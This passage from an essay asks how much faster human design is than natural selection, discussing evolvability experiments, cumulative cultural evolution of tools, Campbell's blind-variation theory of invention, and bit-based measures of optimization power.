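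At first, these populations became better at producing both the three familiar targets and the unfamiliar ones. Later, they kept improving on the familiar targets but got worse at the others. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and they often treat it by adding noise to the training data or penalizing complicated models. Noise helped the gene networks a little. A small fitness penalty for every connection helped much more, and the networks came to produce all eight bodies, but too large a penalty stopped them learning anything. The successful runs lasted nine million generations, although that figure partly reflects how small the team made the mutations to the connections.

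The analogy doesn't yet give consistent predictions about real organisms. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, starts from the more recent finding that very large neural networks generalize better than smaller ones. He predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation will also generalize better, so yeast should outperform bacteria, and animals should outperform yeast. By contrast, Kouvaris and colleagues got their best result by favoring fewer connections. Frank's article contains no new data, so his prediction is still untested. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further and proposes that some biological networks could learn without any selection, if their connections give way slightly under stress.

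### Bacteria that evolved a genetic switch

The remaining reply to the objection is that selection can act on whole lineages. If adaptable lineages survive changes that wipe out others, adaptability can spread even though no individual gains from its future usefulness. Biologists usually expect such selection to be weak, because individuals live and die much faster than lineages do. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) deliberately made it strong in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*.

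The researchers grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in still glass vials. Cells that make large amounts of cellulose form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once the mat exists, mutants that make no cellulose can thrive in it. Each lineage had six days to produce such a mutant, then three days to produce a mat-former again, and the cycle repeated. The researchers restarted the lineage from a single colony each time, so every switch needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. They ran four groups of eight lineages over three years.

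One group died out. In two others, the successful lineages had lost part of their DNA repair, and their mutation rates across the genome rose about 300-fold and 350-fold. In the fourth, a lineage evolved with one gene that mutated about 10,000 times faster than before, while the general mutation rate stayed the same.

This gene, which normally keeps cellulose production off, contained a seven-letter sequence that cells sometimes copied twice by mistake. Cells read the coding parts of DNA three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garbled the rest of the gene and turned cellulose on. Losing the extra copy, or gaining two more, restored the gene and turned cellulose off. Repeated sequences are easy to miscopy, so each added copy made the next switch more likely. Once lineages began switching this way, the share that died each round fell from 26% to 10%.

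The researchers sequenced the bacteria during the experiment to trace how the switch arose. Before it appeared, the gene went through 24 mutations, each of which produced the type of cell needed at the time. Several made cells read the gene more often, which also made copying errors in it more frequent. Mutations that benefited cells immediately therefore created differences between lineages, and the survival of lineages determined which differences lasted.

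In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, made the populations thirty times smaller and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing its extra copy died out in the next round. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as sixteen.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* presents these results as a challenge to the view that evolution works without foresight. But the paper itself calls natural selection blind and says only that mutation "appears to anticipate" the change. The bacteria's gene flipped at random, not because they chose a mutation for its predicted effect, and it flipped often enough that some cell was usually the right type when conditions changed.

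Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their regime was contrived and that selection on lineages is seldom so strict in nature. They expect such selection to be strong in disease-causing bacteria, which have to get past one immune response after another. The long-running *E. coli* experiment provides some evidence from a less artificial setting. Nobody replaced failed lineages in it, yet Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

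### How much of the gap this closes

Mutations that change many parts at once somewhat weaken Yudkowsky's argument about sequence. He allows about a thousand generations for each interdependent part, but a single mutation can reshape a whole beak, and development makes the parts fit together. Bigger workable changes can also bring bigger advantages, and so spread in fewer generations.

A new beak shape in a finch is comparable to an edit to a working program, since both modify parts that already exist. The comparison makes what a programmer does in an afternoon look less remarkable. Selection took hundreds of millions of years to build the finch's older parts, and evolvability doesn't shorten that history, though it may explain why so much variety followed.

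Even if organisms vary in better than random ways, design keeps its other advantages. Evolution still has to test each variant in living organisms, and chance still eliminates most of the good ones. Such variation also helps only in conditions that resemble earlier ones. The bacteria went through dozens of switches before they evolved a reliable way to make them, and Parter's populations did no better than their rivals on unrelated goals. Davy, by contrast, had no earlier generations of lamps that had survived firedamp to draw on when he worked out that metal with small holes would stop a flame.

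Nobody has measured how much evolvability speeds up evolution in nature. Even if the dozenfold gain in Parter's simulations applied to everything selection does, which is a generous assumption, Yudkowsky's ratio of several billion to one would still be hundreds of millions to one. Vinge's much smaller estimate, that people solve problems thousands of times faster than selection, would fall to hundreds of times faster.

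## The view that designers owe their speed to inherited knowledge

Other people invented the programming language, the computer and the idea of an undo command that Yudkowsky's programmer uses. She learned in a few years what had taken them decades or centuries to work out. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures change, think this sort of inheritance explains most human technology, including that of small groups of hunters. In *The cultural evolution of technology* (2013), they write, "People don't invent complex tools, populations do." They attribute complex tools to cumulative culture, in which each generation copies the knowledge and techniques of earlier ones and improves them a little.

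They illustrate the limits of individual cleverness with Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of the 1840s. His crews spent two winters trapped in the ice, the second at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had lived around that island for at least 700 years on seals, fish and caribou. The British had the same mental abilities and two years to use them, but they never worked out how to live off the animals around them. Cold, hungry sailors may not be representative of inventors, though the same thing happened to many other stranded explorers.

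### How a population improves a bow

Bending a bow stretches its back, the side facing away from the archer, and squeezes its belly, the side facing him. Too much strain breaks it. A long bow of dense, springy wood avoids the problem because it doesn't have to bend far. But a long bow is awkward on horseback, and the high Arctic has no suitable wood. Plains Indians, Central Asian herders and Inuit therefore made short bows, which bend more sharply, and combined several tricks to keep them from breaking. They made the limbs thin from front to back, wide near the middle and tapered towards the tips. They shaped the bow to curve away from the archer when unstrung, so that it stored more energy once strung. They also reinforced the back with sinew, which resists stretching. The riders glued it on, while the Inuit lashed it, probably because their glues would not hold in the damp cold.

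These features affect one another, so a beginner working alone would find it very hard to discover the best combination. Boyd and his co-authors describe how a population could find it without anyone understanding the whole bow.

A boy who copies his uncle's bow starts with a weapon that already works. If he improves it and somebody copies him, the improvement outlives him. An animal that can't copy has to start again from whatever its genes provide.

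Fisher explained in 1930, writing about genes, why most improvements are small. About half of all small random changes to an existing design help, but a large one helps only if it points towards the best design, which is much less likely. Improving a decent bow is therefore easier than designing one from nothing.

People also choose whom to copy, and both children and adults tend to copy successful or prestigious people. If your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, you might copy its thickness, its taper and the way he plaits the sinew, even though only the plaiting matters. The useful feature spreads this way, along with the useless ones.

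Copying from several people can produce something new. An Inuit hunter might combine the best local bow-maker's design with a neighbouring hunter's plaiting and get a better bow than either of theirs, without inventing anything. The modern ship's rudder probably began this way, when Baltic shipbuilders combined the fixed steering oar of Norse trading ships with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors.

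Populations can also lose what they know. Copies are usually a little worse than the original, and an expert may die before anyone learns from him. A small population may have no other experts to copy. The isolated Polar Inuit lost both the kayak and the bow when a plague killed everyone who knew how to make them, and got them back only when migrants arrived from Baffin Island. Across ten island societies in Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. A comparison of mostly northern, mainland groups found no such relationship, perhaps because those groups were in frequent contact. *Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes, 2017) argues that there is too little good evidence to say whether technologies generally become more complex over generations.

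Cumulative culture avoids some of the delays Yudkowsky calculates, because people can copy a neighbour's better bow within a lifetime. Boyd and colleagues cite an estimate that artifacts change about fifty times faster per generation than bodies do. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* also concludes that culture solves problems much faster than genetic evolution.

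But copying and tinkering can still be slow. North American blacksmiths took at least a century to give the European axe a heavier, flat-backed head, which made it easier to swing and to hammer with. The rudder took more than five hundred years to reach its modern form. Copying and tinkering therefore can't fully explain how much a programmer can do in an afternoon.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tested whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. They built a wheel with four spokes and put a movable weight on each. Students in Lille, France, had to arrange the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each weight had twelve positions, which gave 20,736 arrangements.

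The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Weights farther out at the top and on the downhill side shift the centre of mass, which gives the wheel a better start. The best wheel is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

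The team arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five, and each student had five trials. The next student in the chain saw that student's last two arrangements and their speeds, and the students' pay depended partly on how well their successors did. After the trials, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs tested whether students understood the effect of inertia, and five tested whether they understood the effect of the centre of mass.

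The average speed on a student's last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the initial gap. Understanding didn't improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing among the three available answers would have given about 3.3.

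In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed, though it was slightly better in the last generation. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, and 18 received one that covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one of these properties did better on questions about that property but worse on questions about the other.

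### Whether understanding really stayed flat

The psychologist François Osiurak had been gathering evidence that people improve technology by reasoning about how it works when he came across the paper. He and his colleagues later noticed a problem with its test, as he recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. One of the three answers students could give for each pair of wheels was "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were right about equally often would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone.

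This would have lowered scores in every generation, so it doesn't explain why they stayed flat, though it could have hidden a small rise. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, and speeds rose again. Scores on the original ten-pair test improved only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of people's wheels. But when the researchers graded the written theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the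 test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing pairs of them. However, the correlation doesn't show that better theories caused the faster wheels, because someone who inherits a fast wheel can describe what it looks like.

Others objected that the Lille students had not worked blindly. The anthropologist Olivier Morin said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the students had avoided adjustments that would reduce both acceleration and speed. Derex's team agreed that intuition had narrowed the search. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, an earlier experimental study of basket-making, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) also argued that reasoning about cause and effect probably helped people plan their first baskets and refine later ones.

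*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, reports two online experiments with 900 people in total that tested how much causal reasoning contributes. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that followed the same rules, with no mention of a wheel. For a third group, the computer gave every slider setting a random payoff that stayed the same throughout the chain of participants, so this group could not use earlier results to predict how untried settings would perform. It could improve only by keeping lucky finds, which is close to how Donald Campbell thought all invention works.

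Payoffs rose over the generations in every group, including the one with random payoffs. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed the wheel's rules earned about 11 pence more per trial, out of a possible 40, than people with random payoffs. Part of this advantage was accidental, because people like symmetrical settings and symmetrical wheels always roll. In the second experiment, the researchers made one weight heavier and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll down the track. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came in the first three generations. After that, people searching for better wheels moved towards settings where the wheel didn't roll at all. Seeing an actual wheel gave no extra advantage in either experiment.

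A tool can therefore improve without its makers understanding it, but understanding speeds up the improvement, particularly while there is still a lot to improve. The studies disagree on whether understanding also grows as the tool gets better, and the answer may depend on how researchers measure understanding. Applying these results to bows or software would be rash without more evidence, because a wheel with four weights is a much simpler problem.

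### From craft to engineering

The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows, and boys start making their own as young as three. In a study described in Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), researchers asked 64 skilled Hadza bow makers how various changes to a bow would affect it, such as increasing the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. The men understood some mechanical trade-offs but not others. Older men didn't understand more than younger ones, and some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. The Hadza nonetheless get most of their meat with these bows.

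Partial understanding is enough while conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc (cassava), a root that can be poisonous unless processed properly. Generations have prepared it safely without knowing why several of the steps are necessary. But if the usual materials run out, a cook who doesn't know what each step does can't easily tell which substitute will work. Modern engineers can often predict which substitute will work because their theories also apply to things nobody has built yet.

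Theory has sometimes come after the technology it explains. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. In the 1760s James Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, found that it wasted most of its steam by heating and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke, and he moved the cooling to a separate chamber. Watt measured and reasoned carefully, but he had no general theory of engines. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen, and physicists turned it into thermodynamics around 1850. In its modern form, Carnot's result is

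largest possible share of heat turned into work = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C can never turn more than about 21% of its heat into work, however well someone builds it. With a hot side at 800°C, the limit is about 73%. An engineer can learn this without building either engine.

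Rudolf Diesel reasoned from theory that if an engine compressed air strongly enough, the air would become hot enough to ignite the fuel without a spark, and the engine would waste much less heat than a steam engine. He published the design in 1893, before any such engine had run. He was right about compression, but his original plan for burning the fuel proved impractical. Although the theory saved him from testing many other kinds of engine, he still needed about four years of trials to produce a good one.

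Diesel had inherited that theory. Theory involves both inheritance and foresight, because people pass it on and it gives them foresight they could not have developed alone. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), by Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, measured a small version of this with the same wheel. None of the 40 people who received no theory had worked out the correct one after five trials. Of the 40 who received it at the start, 45% could state it at the end, and the whole group built faster wheels in the final round than those who received no theory.

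Misleading theories also persisted, and 30% of the people who received one still believed it after five trials. Professional engineers can make the same mistake. In early jet engines, they attached each turbine blade to its disc very close to the part of the blade in the hot gas. The disc overheated, so they had to make it from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. Almost a decade passed before someone solved the problem by moving the attachment point farther from the heat.

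### Inheritance without foresight, and foresight without inheritance

The claim that designers would be slow without inherited knowledge is easily confused with the claim that inherited knowledge would make them fast even without foresight, but the evidence for the two is very different.

The case that designers need inherited knowledge is strong. Franklin's men couldn't recreate the Inuit's knowledge in two years, and 40 people with a wheel couldn't find a two-part theory in five trials. One experiment seems to point the other way. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), 570 students played a game in which they combined simple materials into tools and tools into better tools. Some students played four 25-minute sessions on different days. Others played one session each in chains of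 four, so each chain had the same total time. The students who played all four sessions did much better than the chains. By the fourth session they needed about 3 minutes to rebuild what they had already discovered, compared with nearly 9 minutes for a newcomer who had inherited someone else's list of discoveries.

Inheriting knowledge takes time, and one experienced person can do better than several beginners in the same number of hours. But nobody can practise for a thousand years, and populations are useful mainly because they keep working after each member dies. A lone designer starting from nothing would still be far behind.

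The idea that inherited knowledge is enough without foresight has much less support. The random-payoff chains did improve, but that kind of improvement is limited. The best of 25 random draws will, on average, be in about the top 4% of all possibilities, and finding something as good as the top one in a million takes around a million draws. Copying keeps the best design so far but doesn't make the next one more likely to be good unless good designs resemble one another. They often do, which is why tinkering with bows worked. Most traditional craftsmen also knew something about what their changes would do, so the century it took to improve the axe doesn't show how fast blind copying works.

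### Counting the centuries behind an afternoon

If the programmer relies on centuries of other people's work, perhaps those centuries should count towards her time, depending on what the comparison is for. An estimate of when her next program will be ready should include only the afternoon she spends writing it. But anyone who wants to credit all of her speed to foresight can't ignore the earlier work, because without it she would have no computer to program.

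But if we count the time it took to accumulate the programmer's inherited knowledge, we also have to count the time selection took to produce the animal it modifies. Yudkowsky's figure of several million years for a new adaptation leaves that time out. Both of his figures cover only the latest addition to something that already existed, so his comparison is consistent in that respect. Counting only the programmer's inheritance would make selection look better than it is.

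Counting the full history of both life and technology gives a much smaller ratio. Life is nearly four billion years old, and people have made stone tools for about three million years, so human technology has taken roughly a thousandth as long. Starting instead when modern humans spread out of Africa, about 60,000 years ago, gives a ratio of around 65,000 to one. Neither figure measures relative speed, because a computer and a living cell are not equal amounts of design. But they do show that the ratio of several billion to one depends on leaving out what each side inherited.

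It also makes little sense to count the full history of computing in the time taken to write each program. Millions of programmers share that earlier work, and almost none of it has to be repeated for a new program.

It may be impossible to say exactly how much inherited knowledge and foresight each contribute to a designer's speed. If the programmer lost her inherited knowledge, she would be in much the same position as Franklin's crew. If she kept it but couldn't predict what her code would do, she would have to try changes at random, and a program with a hundred interdependent parts would probably never work. Each makes the other more valuable, so the size of the speed gap between design and natural selection can't by itself show how much of it comes from foresight.

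## The view that invention is itself blind trial and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that foresight came from earlier trial and error, a process he called blind variation and selective retention in a 1960 paper on creative thought. People who ask how much of a designer's speed comes from foresight assume that foresight differs from trial and error.

The idea is older than Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In 1855 the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote of invention that "the only hope of success is to multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who became Campbell's main defender, writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that Darwin bought Bain's book while writing the *Origin* but never read it.

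### Why discovery needs trials that may fail

A guess can teach you something only if you weren't already sure it would work. Campbell concluded that real gains in knowledge come from guesses "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind" (quoted in Kronfeldner, 2010, *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*). Such guesses can fail, so discovery also needs a way to discard the failures.

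The obvious objection is that people don't try just anything. When an engine won't start, a mechanic doesn't check the muffler first. Campbell answered that the mechanic's knowledge is a shortcut derived from earlier trials, by the mechanic or somebody else. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes him as adding that every shortcut still contains blind trials at some level. The mechanic knows to check the fuel and the ignition, but still has to find out which is at fault.

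### Trials that replace other trials

Cziko explains these shortcuts with the example of a blind man looking for the way out of a strange house. He can feel his way along the walls and risk falling downstairs, or he can tap the floor ahead with a cane. A sensor that turned distance into musical pitch would let him search the whole room from his chair. He never knows in advance where the door is, but each device, like sight, replaces a slow or dangerous trial with an easier one.

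Campbell arranged such substitutes in a hierarchy, which has eleven levels in *Without Miracles*. At the bottom, organisms live or die. At successively higher levels, an animal explores by moving about, by looking, and by thinking, which means trying out moves in imagination and rejecting those that fail there. Language, culture and science come higher still.

The levels are nested because trials at one level supply the standards for judging trials at the next. You reject the thought of jumping off a roof because you remember that falls hurt, and falls hurt because animals that didn't mind falling left fewer offspring. Similarly, Davy could reliably reject a lamp with large holes without building it, but only because of his earlier experiments with bottled gas.

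### Degrees of blindness

In this view, a blind search can be systematic, as when someone tries every key on a ring in order without knowing which one will fit. When James Watson was working out how the four chemical bases of DNA pair up, he had four possible combinations to test on molecular models and knew that one of them had to fit. Simonton counts that as blind search, although each combination had a one-in-four chance of being right.

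Campbell gave examples of blindness but no exact definition. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute over the theory had lasted half a century because neither side had defined its terms. Evidence that people's ideas are guided had also led him to a "partially sighted" version of the theory, according to *Honing Theory* (2016). He now describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

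- p is the probability that the idea occurs to the person at the start.
- u is its utility, meaning how well it turns out to work.
- v is how much the person knew about that utility beforehand.

From these he defines

sightedness = p × u × v

blindness = 1 − v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Consider an electrician who replaces a blown fuse with another of the same rating, and an inventor who tries bamboo as the glowing thread in an electric lamp. With invented but plausible numbers, the two choices compare like this:

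| Choice | p | u | v | Sightedness | Blindness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-rated fuse | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Bamboo thread | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

Both choices work, but only the electrician had good reason to expect that. Many ideas fall between these two cases. If p and v are both 0.5 and the idea works perfectly, sightedness and creativity are both 0.25, so the idea is partly guided and partly blind.

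An idea can have almost no sightedness without being blind. For a modern chemist explaining a reaction, phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, has almost no sightedness because it is useless and unlikely to come up. But the idea isn't blind, because the chemist already knows it can't explain the reaction.

Campbell's conclusion follows algebraically from these definitions. Creativity contains the factor 1 − v, so a creative idea must be at least partly blind. Simonton acknowledges that anyone who rejects his definition of creativity can also reject the theory.

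### Filaments, landing gear and sketches

In 1878 Thomas Edison set out to light many houses from one central station. Without having to build a ruinously expensive network, he worked out that the lamp's filament (the thread that glows) needed a high electrical resistance. Such a lamp gives the same light with less current, so the cables need less copper.

Edison couldn't predict from the calculation which material would last. He had already tried carbon and given it up. He spent much of the next year on platinum, then returned to carbon, and in October 1879 a carbonised cotton thread burned for more than thirteen hours. By his own account, he went on to test thousands of plant fibres, and he settled on bamboo. Simonton notes that a filament had to meet several requirements at once, and that most of the filaments Edison tested failed at least one.

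Edison's search supports both sides. He used theory to rule out whole classes of lamp without building them, but within the remaining class he had to try one fibre after another.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, applied Campbell's theory to aircraft in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) and in a later study of landing gear. In the early 1930s, John Northrop was building fast aeroplanes with fixed wheels inside streamlined covers, though wheels that fold away in flight now look like the obvious choice. Folding wheels reduced drag but added weight and machinery, and Vincenti argued that designers couldn't have known at the time which arrangement would prevail. Folding wheels prevailed as aeroplanes became faster and drag mattered more.

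Vincenti also took up the idea of substitute trials. A calculation, or a test in a wind tunnel like the one the Wright brothers used, can eliminate a bad wing without a crash. But the landing-gear case only modestly supports the view that invention is blind, because Northrop and his rivals all knew that exposed wheels caused drag and were choosing among a few sensible ways to reduce it.

Simonton looked for evidence in whole careers. In 1985 he proposed that if creators can't tell which of their works will succeed, those who produce more should have more successes but the same success rate. He later called this the equal-odds rule. Several studies have since challenged it, and he no longer regards it as a test of Campbell's theory. A published work contains many ideas that its creator has already selected, and other people judge its success. Even a constant success rate would therefore be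 little evidence of how blind the original guesses were.

He also studied Picasso's 45 dated sketches for the painting *Guernica*. He separated them into 79 figures and asked people to arrange the figures by how close they seemed to the finished painting. The judges largely agreed with one another, and their order showed that Picasso had not moved steadily towards the final version. One abandoned sketch, for example, shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder.

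Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, replies that Picasso may have switched from one part of the painting to another, which would look like going backwards, and that an abandoned sketch may have taught him something he needed for the next. These are good objections, and a painter's sketches are also a poor guide to how engineers search.

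### The objection that inventors aim their guesses

Campbell's critics accept that inventors make mistakes. They object that inventors are more likely to try things that will work, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. The psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed to studies in which experts did better than novices on problems that required some creativity. He also compared the theory to a religious faith.

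Gabora argues that if people's guesses are directed, selection is the wrong explanation for their success. Natural selection explains the spread of black moths because soot did not make black mutations more common. If it had, the extra mutations would explain part of the moths' change of colour. In Gabora's view, creative people have a few intelligent ideas rather than many blind ones, because memory links things that share features. Each attempt also changes what they are looking for, so their ideas never compete under fixed rules, whereas animals in one generation roughly do.

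Kronfeldner makes the objection more precise by separating three meanings of "blind". The first is that all trials are equally likely, which isn't true of mutations, since some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. The second, which Campbell later preferred, is that nobody knows in advance whether a trial will succeed. The third is that a trial's usefulness has no influence on whether it occurs. Biologists mean this when they call mutation undirected, and inventors are not blind in this sense.

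Her example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both think of the ring and judge it, so ideas he would have rejected were less likely to occur to him.

One reply is that evolution's trials are biased too. Past selection has shaped how finches' beaks and bacterial genes vary, much as past experience shapes an inventor's guesses. Kronfeldner answers that these biases come from earlier conditions, while an inventor also responds to the present problem. Davy, for instance, began his experiments because of the explosion at Felling.

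Another reply is that the blind trials happen unconsciously. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described lying awake after drinking black coffee, with ideas colliding until pairs locked together. He suggested that the mind combines ideas blindly and that only the promising combinations reach awareness. Kronfeldner cites experimental evidence against this. A longer break from a problem didn't by itself make sudden insight more likely, but insight did become more likely when people had got stuck and then came across a useful clue during the break.

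Campbell's remaining point, that inventors can't be certain, is true but doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, whose argument requires only that predictions be right much more often than chance. Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides largely agree on the facts and disagree about whether to call them Darwinian.

### Whether the theory can be refuted

If blindness has degrees, almost any invention can count as partly blind. Simonton nevertheless argues that the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually had their best idea first. Blind search should produce many ideas before a good one, and their quality shouldn't improve steadily along the way. A single case can't settle this, because a first guess may succeed by luck, so he recommends collecting a large and representative sample of well-documented discoveries.

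The test is real but weak, because the critics also expect inventors to fail often, so a long list of failures wouldn't show who was right. A more informative test would compare the number of trials the inventor made with an estimate of how many a random search of the same options would have needed. The slider experiments by Derex's team come close to this. People did better in them than those with random payoffs, which shows that their trials were not completely blind.

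Campbell's broader claim is harder to test. *Without Miracles* concedes that a selection theory of knowledge may be true by definition if stated as a necessity. Cziko prefers to treat it as a prediction that wherever one thing comes to fit another, researchers will find mechanisms of variation, selection and retention. But if a shortcut can come from any earlier trial, however long ago, finding no blind trials in an inventor's notebook won't refute the theory. Evolution produced the inventor's brain, so there are blind trials somewhere in the history, but that tells us little about how blind the inventor's guesses are now.

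### Cheaper and better-aimed trials

If Campbell is right, design and natural selection both work by trial and selection, and differ only in how long each trial takes and how well it is aimed. Their speeds could still differ enormously. Suppose a problem has a million possible answers, only one is right, and testing each takes a year. Knowledge that narrows the list to a hundred reduces the number of trials ten-thousandfold. If a test then takes an hour instead of a year, each trial is nearly 9,000 times faster. Together these changes make the search almost 90 million times faster, even though the searcher still chooses blindly among the remaining hundred answers. Natural selection makes up some of the difference by testing many variants at once, while people, as Kronfeldner notes, usually try ideas one after another.

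Much of what designers do isn't discovery in Campbell's sense. Simonton classes using the quadratic formula as expertise, even on an equation nobody has solved before, because the method is known to work. Most of the hundred parts that Yudkowsky's programmer writes in an afternoon are probably like this. Simonton also excludes calculations that use the error in each attempt to bring the next one closer to the answer. Debugging often works in a similar way. Campbell's theory may explain how people acquired these methods, but it explains little about how fast someone can work once she has them.

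This view applies more directly where known methods no longer give an answer, as happened to Edison once he had calculated the resistance he needed. A better theory of materials might have reduced his thousands of fibres to a dozen, and a faster test might have let him try them all in a week. But unless the theory could identify bamboo with certainty, he would still have had to test the fibres in a lamp to see how long they burned.

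## Which quantity is being compared

The biologist Cynthia Kenyon remarked, at a dinner Yudkowsky attended, that one hour of a graduate student's work can achieve things that a billion years of evolution could not. Yudkowsky repeats the remark in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. It implies a ratio of about nine trillion to one, while Yudkowsky's own figures give several billion to one and Vinge's give thousands to one. A speed is an amount gained divided by an amount spent, and none of the three specified both amounts, so it isn't clear that they disagree.

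The answer depends heavily on which quantity is compared. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene variant that gives its carriers 3% more offspring needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. By comparison, a programmer might spend four hours writing an undo command and then run one test.

### What each side gains

The most concrete measure of gain is performance on a task. AI Impacts, a research group that compares evolved and engineered solutions, rates aeroplanes by how far they move a kilogram on one joule of energy. The same unit works for birds, and anyone can check the figures. But this kind of measure covers only one ability at a time, and a bird also has to find its own fuel, heal and lay eggs. It also can't be applied to the example, because the gene variant and the undo command don't perform the same task.

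Information seems more general, since both genes and programs are strings of symbols. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* (Jiang and Xu, 2010) estimates the least genomic information needed to build various organisms. Its figures run from thousands of bits for viruses to hundreds of millions for humans, counting about 13% of the human genome. Hundreds of millions of bits is tens of megabytes. Many phone apps are bigger than that, but their size doesn't make them greater achievements. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to a similar mistake by managers who counted lines of code as output, and thought they should count them as "lines spent" instead.

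Counting working parts, as Yudkowsky does with his programmer, has the same weakness.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would work for any goal, and he proposed one in two posts from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. List all the possible outcomes, rank them, and find what share of them is at least as good as the one the process reached. Then

optimization power in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

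where log₂ gives the number of times you would have to halve the possibilities to get down to that share. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because a quarter of them are at least as good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target is worth about 20.

Biologists use a very similar quantity. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines functional information from the share of a system's possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as a given one. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) extends the idea to stars and minerals, in which stable arrangements outlast unstable ones. This kind of measure doesn't require a mind, a plan or offspring, so it can apply to both moths and lamps.

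The score depends heavily on which outcomes go on the list. Suppose the gene variant changes one letter in a genome of a billion letters. There are three billion such changes, so if this is the best of them, selection scores about 31 bits. The undo command might be a thousand characters long. Compared with all strings of that length, nearly all of which are gibberish, a working command could score thousands of bits, mostly for correct spelling and punctuation. Compared with the 64 versions that competent programmers might plausibly have written, the best one scores only 6 bits. The programmer can therefore score far higher than selection or much lower. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, argued that choosing this baseline is basically the entire problem.

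The measure also records rank but not the size of the gain. The best available variant gets the same score whether it is slightly better than the next best or 30% better. The review considers a fix that weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one. But then adding to the list a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can make the scores arbitrarily low.

Measuring optimization in bits also leaves out effort. A thief who opens a six-digit lock by trying every combination scores about 20 bits, the same as one who finds the number on a note. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if effort doesn't count, the best method is usually to try every option.

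Another reader, Toby, raised a related problem in a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a Yudkowsky post from the same autumn. Suppose the task is to produce ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, yet it is obviously harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that does it. A searcher who could only submit whole strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but a comparison of speeds also needs to include the effort required.

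### What each side spends

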